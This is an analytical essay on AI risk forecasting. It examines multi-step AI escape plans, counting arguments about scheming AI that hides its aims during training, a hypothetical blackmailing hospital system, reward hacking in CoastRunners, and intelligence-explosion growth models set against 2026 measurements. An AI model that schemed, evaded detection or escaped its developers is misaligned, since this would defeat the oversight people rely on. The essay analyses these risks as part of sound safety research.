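Urban's comparison with chimps and ants needs more than a ranking. He assumes that one step above us is the same kind of gap as one step below us, so that we can use our relationship with chimps to predict a machine's relationship with us. That assumption is meaningless without a unit for the steps. Bostrom's timetable needs a scale on which distance predicts development time. Kelly's objections, and those of Chilson and Schwitzgebel, are serious problems for both the comparison and the timetable.

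Other arguments hardly depend on the scale. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus is worried about one ability, whether or not the system can do everyday tasks. An AI that took control of important computer networks might need to be good at hacking, planning and deceiving people, but it wouldn't have to score higher than us on a general measure. Even the argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a quantity such as the speed of AI research, which is much easier to define than intelligence. Kelly presents his objection as a reason to doubt that AI will take over, but it doesn't apply to these arguments. The reply from CITP points out that AI could still surpass us even if all of his claims were true.

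The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by Brundage, makes better use of the idea that intelligence has many parts. He argues that if being intelligent means having many good mental modules, there is "no one place to improve it", so a single project is unlikely to race far ahead of the rest of the world. This challenges a particular premise, and its strength depends on how AI systems improve. The objection would be right if engineers had to build each ability separately, but it is weaker if more computing power or a better training method improves many abilities at once, as often happens with large language models.

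The staircase also includes steps far above us, but drawing them isn't evidence that they exist. Kelly asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the maximum. Chess programs showed long ago that we aren't at the maximum in chess, but they don't show how much room there is above us in, say, politics. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also quoted by Brundage, suggested that AI might one day hit a wall of complexity that human intelligence faces too.

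### Ten steps that all have to work

In some arguments, the steps are stages of a task rather than levels of intelligence. An AI trying to escape from its developers' computers might have to find a weakness, exploit it, avoid detection, copy itself, pay for a new server, and so on. Proponents claim that steady improvement at each stage can make the whole plan go from hopeless to reliable quite suddenly.

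Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of them have to succeed, and each has the same chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that the plan works is then the chance for one step raised to the tenth power:

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If researchers record only whether the whole plan works, they will see almost no change as the reliability of each step rises from 50% to 70%. Gradual AI progress therefore does not guarantee that dangerous abilities will arrive gradually. This is also a reason to test the steps separately, which would show the improvement much earlier.

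The calculation doesn't include time, so it doesn't by itself support the word "suddenly." When the probability of success at each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the odds go from 4:1 to 19:1, and at 0.99 they reach 99:1, so each improvement is about fivefold. The plan's chance of success rises from 11% to 90% in one year if each improvement takes engineers six months, and in twenty years if each takes ten years.

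Chess ratings are a common example of the same effect. A player rated 400 points below their opponent can expect to score about 9%, and a player rated 400 points above can expect about 91%. A program that gains 50 points a year would take 16 years to go from the first rating to the second. The reversal would be dramatic, but people would have plenty of time to notice it.

The result also depends on features that the simple calculation leaves out. If the AI always notices a failed step and can retry it once, each step's reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.96, and the plan's chance of success rises from 11% to 66%. If failed attempts have no consequences and the AI can make ten independent attempts at the whole plan, an 11% chance per attempt gives it a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. But a plan with a hundred steps would succeed only 37% of the time, even with a reliability of 0.99 per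 step. The first failed attempt might also alert the people in charge, who could then make the remaining steps harder. The calculation doesn't include these defenders, so we can't use it to judge whether they would have time to react.

This argument depends on all ten abilities being high at the same time, but not on a single scale of intelligence. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 20% of the time, the plan works only 18% of the time. If AI is the strange intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, one weak step could for years keep an otherwise very capable system from reliably carrying out such plans. But improving that step to 99% would raise the plan's chance of success from 18% to 90%, so uneven abilities could delay that rise and also make it more abrupt.

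### Counting possible designs

Some arguments infer what future AI systems will probably be like from the number of possible systems of each kind. The best-known example is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to hide other aims it means to pursue later. According to the argument, many aims would give an AI a reason to scheme, but only a few would lead it to behave well honestly. Among the possible systems that do well in training, there are therefore more schemers than honest systems, so training will probably produce a schemer.

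Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has compared this kind of reasoning to an argument about aeroplane windows. Ten windows, each open or closed, have 1,024 possible arrangements, and only one has every window closed. If aeroplane makers picked an arrangement at random, at least one window would be open 99.9% of the time. Passengers don't worry about this because they know the makers don't pick at random.

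The windows show what is missing from the argument. To find the probability of a kind of design, we need to know how many designs of that kind there are, and also how likely the process is to produce each one:

probability of a kind = (number of designs × average chance of each) / (the same product, added up over all kinds)

A counting argument compares the number of possible schemers with the number of possible honest systems, but it leaves out how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose there are a thousand possible schemers for every honest system. If training is ten times as likely to produce any given honest system as any given schemer, the probability of getting a schemer is still 99%. If it is ten thousand times as likely, the probability falls to 9%.

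Neural networks offer some evidence of how large that missing number can be. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, construct a parallel argument about overfitting, which happens when a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to get all 992 right while giving arbitrary answers to everything else has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways do terribly on new sums. The network
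 learned to handle sums it hadn't seen, although counting would have predicted that it would almost certainly do terribly on them.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad solutions. The researchers deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples, and got networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. These bad networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training still didn't produce them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

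Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. We could say that a die can land on any of six faces, or that it can come to rest at any angle, in which case it should usually end up balanced on an edge or a corner. We could also give every event a probability of 50%, because it either happens or doesn't. Belrose and Pope conclude that without this principle, there is very little reason to worry about scheming.

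Critics of Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming attacked its counting argument, but he had already said that he preferred a looser version. On that version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we know why training would avoid it. In his reply, Carlsmith imagines that a man called Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to guess that he probably had Chinese food. We then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have given us the wrong answer about his leisure activities, but that is very little evidence about where he ate.

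Carlsmith says that to argue from overfitting to scheming, someone has to identify a property that training favours and show that honest systems have it and schemers don't. This is the best point in his reply. Testing a network on new examples reveals overfitting, but a schemer would do well on those tests because it wants to look honest. An open window on an aeroplane is also easy to notice. These examples therefore show that a selection process can avoid a defect even when defective outcomes far outnumber sound ones, but not that training will do so when developers can't see the defect.

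But Carlsmith's looser argument is weaker than it looks if we are very unsure which kind of system training favors. Suppose again that there are a thousand schemers for every honest system, and that training could favor either kind by up to ten thousand to one, with every power of ten in between equally likely. The count then raises the probability of a schemer from 50% to about 87%. If training could favor either kind by up to 10^1000 to one, which is tiny compared with the numbers in the addition example, the probability stays at about 50%. The 50% is itself an assumption, since it comes from treating the two directions as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again.

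Belrose and Pope are therefore right that the count is poor evidence, but this doesn't justify their confidence that schemers are unlikely. Someone with no information about what training favours has no good reason to assign scheming either a very low or a very high probability. Carlsmith himself says that real evidence about what training favours would matter much more than the count. He also points out that some other arguments for scheming follow the path training takes rather than just comparing the numbers of possible results.

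### Thought experiments without a training process

Garfinkel has a similar complaint about the toy thought experiments in early writing on AI risk. In the most famous one, somebody gives an extremely capable AI the goal of making paperclips, and it turns the whole world into paperclips. This AI has all its abilities before anyone gives it a goal. Real developers shape a system's abilities and goals through much of the same training, and they usually see it behave badly in small ways before it can do so in large ones. If it kept destroying property to make paperclips, they would probably change something before making it more powerful.

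The paperclip story can work without a realistic training process if it is only meant as a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically have sensible goals. It would need one to support a forecast that AI systems will end up with goals like this.

Researchers disagree about whether a system's goal can be separated from its abilities. Belrose and Pope argue that developers are unlikely to build an AI with a "goal slot" whose contents could be swapped without changing anything else, because training a whole system for its task generally works better. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many plans and chooses the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that, given enough plans, the system would pick odd ones, such as constantly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating, but wouldn't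 pick a plan to blackmail the management, even though that might also prevent lawsuits. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals clearly explain some human behaviour, as when somebody books a flight to New York because they want to go there, and that AI systems might become goal-directed in the same way.

Experiments can supply some of what these thought experiments leave out. The boat in CoastRunners, for example, learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. This shows that training can select behaviour the designers didn't want, but they noticed this behaviour easily. To learn about scheming, researchers would have to find out what training selects when good and bad systems behave identically in every test the developers run. They could start by deliberately training some systems to have hidden aims, then checking whether further training removes the aims or only teaches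 the systems to hide them better.

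## Find the quantity on which a feedback loop turns: the case of the intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published an argument that many later accounts of an intelligence explosion build on. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

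But a series of improvements can go on forever and add up to very little. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires improvements that stay large or arrive faster and faster, and a machine's skill at design doesn't guarantee either.

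### An equation that reaches infinity

In 2008, during a dispute with Robin Hanson over how to forecast such things, Yudkowsky used a toy equation for self-improvement:

dy/dt = e^y

If y is a machine's level of ability, then dy/dt is the speed at which it rises, and each extra unit of y makes that speed about 2.7 times as high. Each unit therefore takes about 37% as long as the one before. An endless series of steps that shrink like this fits into a limited time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. The exact solution is

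y = −ln(C − t)

where C depends on the starting level. When t reaches C, y becomes infinite.

The equation must stop holding at some point before C, but it doesn't determine when. Suppose y starts at 0 and C is a year away. One day before C, y is 5.9, and a thirtieth of a second before C it is only about 21. If a unit of y is one IQ point, the machine has improved modestly by then, but if each unit multiplies its research output by 2.7, its output has risen about a billionfold. The equation has y going to infinity at C in both cases, so the infinity doesn't show how capable the machine gets while the equation still holds.

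The infinity does show that nothing within a loop this strong slows it down. But e^y was an assumption, and a weaker loop behaves differently. With dy/dt = √y, a more capable machine still improves faster than a less capable one, but each doubling of y takes 41% longer than the last, and y never becomes infinite.

### When each doubling comes faster than the last

More recent models replace "ability" with quantities that someone could in principle measure. Many describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed.

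Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months. The tipping point is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before.

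The general version uses A for the level of AI software:

growth rate of A = k × (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to A, so that

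growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, meaning the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

Here are two illustrative cases in which the first doubling takes one month:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
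|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 7.5 months | 17 months |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 11 months | 64 months |
| Time for all doublings | 15 months | No end |

In both cases, AI systems do research and build better AI systems, which then do more research. Only β differs. The existence of such a loop is therefore no reason to expect one case rather than the other, so evidence for a lasting explosion has to be evidence about r.

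Over a shorter period, the length of the first doubling can matter more than r. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) measures progress by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, and counts a thousandfold increase as about three years of recent progress. If the first doubling takes a month, only the loop with r = 1.2 achieves that increase within a year. If it takes 11 days, as Forethought's median assumptions imply, both loops do, the one with r = 1.2 in about three months and the other in about six. If it takes two months, neither does. So someone who predicts three years of progress in one year needs evidence about how long the first doubling takes, and could be right even if r is below 1.

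These equations also treat progress as continuous, but a new AI system may need months of training before it can do any research. If each generation takes three months to train and is twice as good as the last, there are four doublings a year, whatever r is. Forethought answers that researchers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could train a system in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve it. Training time would then delay the acceleration rather than prevent it, but only if researchers can keep shortening the runs.

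### Estimating r from past progress

To estimate r, researchers count how many times the efficiency of some kind of software has doubled and divide by the number of times the research effort behind it has doubled. The research group Epoch AI has done this for several kinds of software, using the number of researchers in the field as a measure of effort. Forethought reports its central estimates:

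| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data a system needs) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI, but the 90% range for its r runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data allow both explosion and slowdown. A cruder estimate for algorithms in general gives an r of about 4, because the median type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year while the number of programmers and computer-science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Forethought recommends being especially cautious about that figure.

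The raw estimates then need adjusting. Forethought thinks r could be up to twice as high because several kinds of improvement multiply one another, and perhaps twice as high again because efficiency data miss new abilities. Its best guess is therefore between 1 and 4. But the data come from a period when researchers' computing power was growing every year, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2. Each adjustment is about a factor of two, more than enough to move an estimate of 1.4 across the threshold.

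A few months later, Forethought used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gave a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate after AI had taken over all the research. That 60% comes directly from the range, because the model spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which puts about 58% of it on values of r above 1. If the range were a quarter lower, from 0.3 to 2.7, the probability would be about 45%. Nobody could confidently choose between those two ranges using the existing data.

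The same model also takes as inputs an initial speed-up (from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8) and a distance to the limits of software (from 6 to 16 factors of ten). Combining all these ranges gives a probability of about 60% that AI would fit at least three years of progress into one year, and about 20% that it would fit in at least ten. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers. The numbers are more useful for showing which assumptions matter.

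In a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, the author questions what the historical data measure. His or her best guess is that better software now cuts the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about ten each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Some estimates of r assumed a factor of only three. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings and a factor of three is 1.6, so using the higher figure would roughly double r if nothing else changed.

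But much of this progress may have come from building larger models. The newsletter describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a tiny training run, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 30 times as much computing power, it was 26 times as efficient. If the trend continues up to the size of recent large models, this and later innovations together increase efficiency more than 20,000-fold, with most of the gain coming from two innovations that work better at larger scales. Someone who credited researchers with the whole gain would greatly overestimate r for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

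This evidence has weaknesses too, since the experiments were at least 100,000 times smaller than the training runs they are supposed to explain. Better training data may also account for much of the progress, and it isn't clear how far gains from data depend on scale. Epoch AI's author came to think a software intelligence explosion less likely, but did not rule it out.

### A fixed supply of chips

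AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to train large models. Unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results. This is the compute bottleneck, and economists have a standard formula for situations like it:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is computing power, L is research labour, and Y is the speed of software progress, all equal to 1 today. Each input has a share of 0.5. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows, so the speed can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed.

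The formula gives these speeds for a fixed stock of chips:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A ceiling would eventually stop the explosion even if r is 1.2, because improvements would keep getting harder to find once extra labour hardly helped. With ρ = −0.1, however, progress might become hundreds of times faster than today before it slowed down.

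According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. One estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed if it held for AI research. Forethought argues against applying these estimates to AI research.

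The most damaging objection is that nobody has tested the formula over anything like the range an intelligence explosion could cover. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. This objection applies equally to the ceiling of 32 and to Forethought's earlier assumption that ρ is 0 and there is no ceiling.

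The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies need time to invent methods that suit the inputs they have plenty of. Very fast AI researchers might invent such methods in days or weeks.

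Another objection is that K measures the wrong thing. Researchers need experiments, and more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that these experiments grow along with the models. Forethought replies that the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet progress hasn't slowed. This is a good point against a strict bottleneck, though progress might have been faster with more large experiments.

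Forethought also argues that the ceilings are too low. It finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible, because abundant AI labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. This is still an intuition about ρ, but stating it as a maximum speed helps, because AI researchers can have an informed opinion about that and hardly anyone has one about ρ. Finally, a bottleneck stops the explosion only if it blocks every route to better AI, and some routes, such as building better tools around an existing model, need few large experiments.

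Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value makes little difference early on. But in the table, a thousandfold increase in labour already gives a speed of 32 when ρ is 0 and 10 when ρ is −0.2. Forethought's author puts the chance of at least five factors of ten of progress in under a year, without more hardware, at 10–40%. Epoch AI's author leans towards strong bottlenecks but gives about 15% for a very similar outcome, so the two disagree much more about the argument than about the probability.

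### What company data can and cannot settle

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and computing power replace each other in AI research itself. They use σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = 0 corresponds to σ = 1. Their conditions for a software intelligence explosion are:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to be above 1. With equal shares, an r of 1.4 becomes 0.7, which isn't enough.
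- If σ is below 1, improvements have to get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how companies responded to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily substitute computing power for researchers, it should respond by buying much more computing power per researcher. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means the two inputs replace each other easily and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an explosion.

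They then repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw computing power. Models have grown so much that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, and the new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether the input is measured as computing power or as experiments.

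The data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate isn't secure either. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of 1, where a ceiling exists. (With equal shares the ceiling would be about 300 times today's speed, so it might not matter for a long time.)

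Experiments could give better evidence than historical data, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials. A company could give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. The amounts would have to differ greatly, because the table's rows differ little when labour rises only tenfold. With a thousandth of its usual computing power, a team would work at about 1/32 of its normal speed if ρ = 0, but at about 1/96 if ρ = −0.2 and 1/206 if ρ = −0.4.

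Such a trial would also test whether the two inputs have equal shares. AI researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast guessed that they would work 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. With equal shares and ρ = 0, the formula gives a 68% slowdown. If the researchers are right, computing power matters less than these models usually assume, at least for cuts of that size.

Epoch AI suggests repeating the scaling experiments with much more computing power to find out which innovations depend on scale. This would help separate what researchers contributed from what larger training runs contributed. But a test at the scale of the largest models costs about as much as training one, so few organisations could afford it.

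### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of an intelligence explosion have given far too little evidence for the growth they predict. They claim that AI systems will improve at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until the systems are far more intelligent than any human. Sustained accelerating growth is unusual, so Thorstad thinks the claim needs very strong evidence. He also gives reasons to expect slower growth: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, physical resources are limited, and performance often rises much more slowly than the inputs that produce it.

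Thorstad cites research on computer chips as an example of ideas getting harder to find. Doubling chip density roughly every two years now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over the four decades or so that the research covers, research effort doubled about 4.2 times while density doubled about 21 times, which gives an r of about 5. Forethought's estimates for computing hardware are similar, at about 5 to 7. So ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. The difficulty of finding ideas is no argument against an explosion until someone compares it with the gains, though this example doesn't show that r is high for AI software.

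Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer. Chess programs, for instance, have needed exponentially more computing power for roughly steady gains in rating. A defender can reply that a steady gain in rating may have large effects, or that the loop needs only more AI researchers, not cleverer ones. The second reply makes the mathematics easier, but it assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. These models also depend on how much research output increases with intelligence, which nobody has measured well.

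We know from physical limits that an explosion must end, but not how far it would get first. Forethought estimates that software could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, but this range involves a lot of guesswork. If the true figure were one, the loop could never make software more than ten times as efficient, however high r was.

Some defenders answer the demand for strong evidence by pointing out that the growth of the world economy accelerated over thousands of years. That growth was much slower than any software intelligence explosion would be, and it stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. Thorstad seems right that nobody should accept sustained acceleration on the basis of Good's argument. But his objections don't establish that r is below 1. They are reasons to expect a large β, a negative ρ or a low limit, and how much they should reduce someone's credence depends on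 the values of these quantities.

### What the 2026 measurements add

For most of this debate, few people outside AI companies could see how much AI was contributing to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes publishing how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The 26% figure for August comes from the first of these measurements and refers to work led by Anthropic's model Claude.

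This figure bears on how much of the research AI can take over, which the equations above set at 100%. It doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if AI has taken over tasks that weren't delaying the research. The figures on computing power could help estimate the shares in the bottleneck formula, but not ρ, which depends on what happens when the balance changes a great deal.

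Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has tried to estimate how much faster research has become, and says that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The estimate is difficult because research includes much more than coding. If coding used to take half of a project's time and everything else still takes as long as before, even instant coding would only double the project's speed. An eightfold rise in code then suggests either that the other work has also sped up or that much of the extra code contributes little.

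Another part of research is deciding what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, in which Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This bears on whether AI labour can replace human labour throughout the research process, but does not show whether the better choices lead to better models.

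The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods of analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

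According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, this is evidence for the second part of the loop, for which there was very little until recently.

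Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this result to estimate how much AI labour has contributed. Computing power also drives overall progress, and its growth hasn't accelerated, so software progress must have sped up more than overall progress, perhaps by a factor of two to three. If labour and computing power are equally important and ρ is 0, labour must have increased by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. However, METR (2026) had earlier criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

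Cotra's calculation assumes a value of ρ, so it can't also be evidence for that value. In the table of speeds, ten times the labour makes software progress 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0, 2.8 times if it is −0.2, and 2.4 times if it is −0.4. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than these differences. The measurements count against the most severe bottleneck, with a ceiling of 2, but they can't distinguish a ceiling of 6 from no ceiling. Lorica reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a bottleneck that appears only after a hundredfold increase in labour would not be visible yet. Anthropic expects computing power to matter eventually. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, computing power is the only limit on the pace of progress.

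The acceleration is also weaker evidence about r than it seems. AI's share of the research is still rising, and each increase speeds up progress whether r is 1.2 or 0.8. That source of acceleration ends when AI does all the research. After that, whether the doublings keep getting shorter depends only on r. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Even if that date is right, the extrapolation doesn't show what happens afterwards.

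METR's result should therefore change some credences more than others. Suppose someone gives 50% to the claim that r is above 1, and also 50% to the claim that AI will make software progress at least eight times as fast when it first takes over all the research. They might think a result like METR's had a 50% chance if r is above 1 and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, and their credence rises to about 56%. For the claim about the initial speed-up, they might put the chances at 60% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, which gives a ratio of 3 and a credence of 75%. These numbers are invented, but the second update should probably be larger because METR measured a speed-up, not r.

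Estimating r would require a company to publish its total research effort, including AI labour, and the gains in software efficiency that didn't come from larger training runs. If software became ten times as efficient, r would be about 1.7 if cumulative effort had quadrupled and about 0.8 if it had risen sixteenfold.

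## Compare the sketch with rival accounts of the same data

A model can fit all the available data and still forecast badly, because a very different model may fit the same data equally well. This is underconstraint, and it matters most when a forecast concerns conditions that the data don't cover. Nobody has data on what happens when AI does all the AI research, so every forecast of an intelligence explosion has this problem to some degree. In December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how to deal with it, and people had much the same argument in 2025 about a forecast called AI 2027.

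### Test near, apply far

In a long series of blog posts in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI system could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky expected this to happen at some point, while Hanson expected any such burst of growth to spread through the whole economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and their comments on them.

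In "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson complains that new mechanisms are too easy to invent. An astronomer who explains the huge voids in the universe by a new kind of matter should first try to find or make some of it nearby. Someone who doubts that betting markets can predict the distant future should test them on topics that produce many similar forecasts in a short time. Hanson thinks we should reason about things we know little about using ideas that have already worked on things we know well.

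He also had a familiar example of the feedback loop. In 1962 the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the computer mouse and a working hypertext system, and its 1968 demonstration impressed the computer world. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

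Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, like bonds that pay so little interest that you can hardly buy any more bonds with it. This is a fair reply, but it means Engelbart's failure fits both the account that loops of this kind generally fizzle out and the account that only the weak ones do.

Yudkowsky also asked what tested ideas could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. So his rule can fail when something really new is coming. But he didn't think this made untested ideas any more trustworthy.

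### What is Moore's law a function of?

The next day, in "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky argued that fitting past data is a weaker test than it sounds. His example was an economic model in which people get new ideas by combining three old ones. With 100 old ideas there are 161,700 combinations, and with 200 there are about 1.3 million, so there are always more ideas than people to explore them. But any other model with more ideas than explorers would fit the data equally well, so neither the fit nor the forecast depends on the model's account of where ideas come from.

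His main example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which Yudkowsky took to be 18 months. The doublings might depend on calendar time, on how long researchers have spent thinking, or on investment that grows exponentially but brings diminishing returns. As long as researchers have human brains, which run at a constant speed, 18 months of calendar time is also 18 months of thinking, so we can't tell from the history of chips which of the two matters.

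They would come apart if the researchers were themselves programs running on the chips they design. Each doubling of chip speed would then double the speed of their thinking. The last row of this table adds a mixed account, in which a doubling takes nine months of thinking and nine months of building factories, and the factories don't get any faster:

| What a doubling takes | First three doublings | Ten doublings |
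|---|---|---|
| 18 months of calendar time | 18, 18 and 18 months | 15 years |
| 18 months of thinking | 18, 9 and 4.5 months | 3 years |
| 9 months of thinking and 9 of building | 18, 13.5 and 11.25 months | 9 years |

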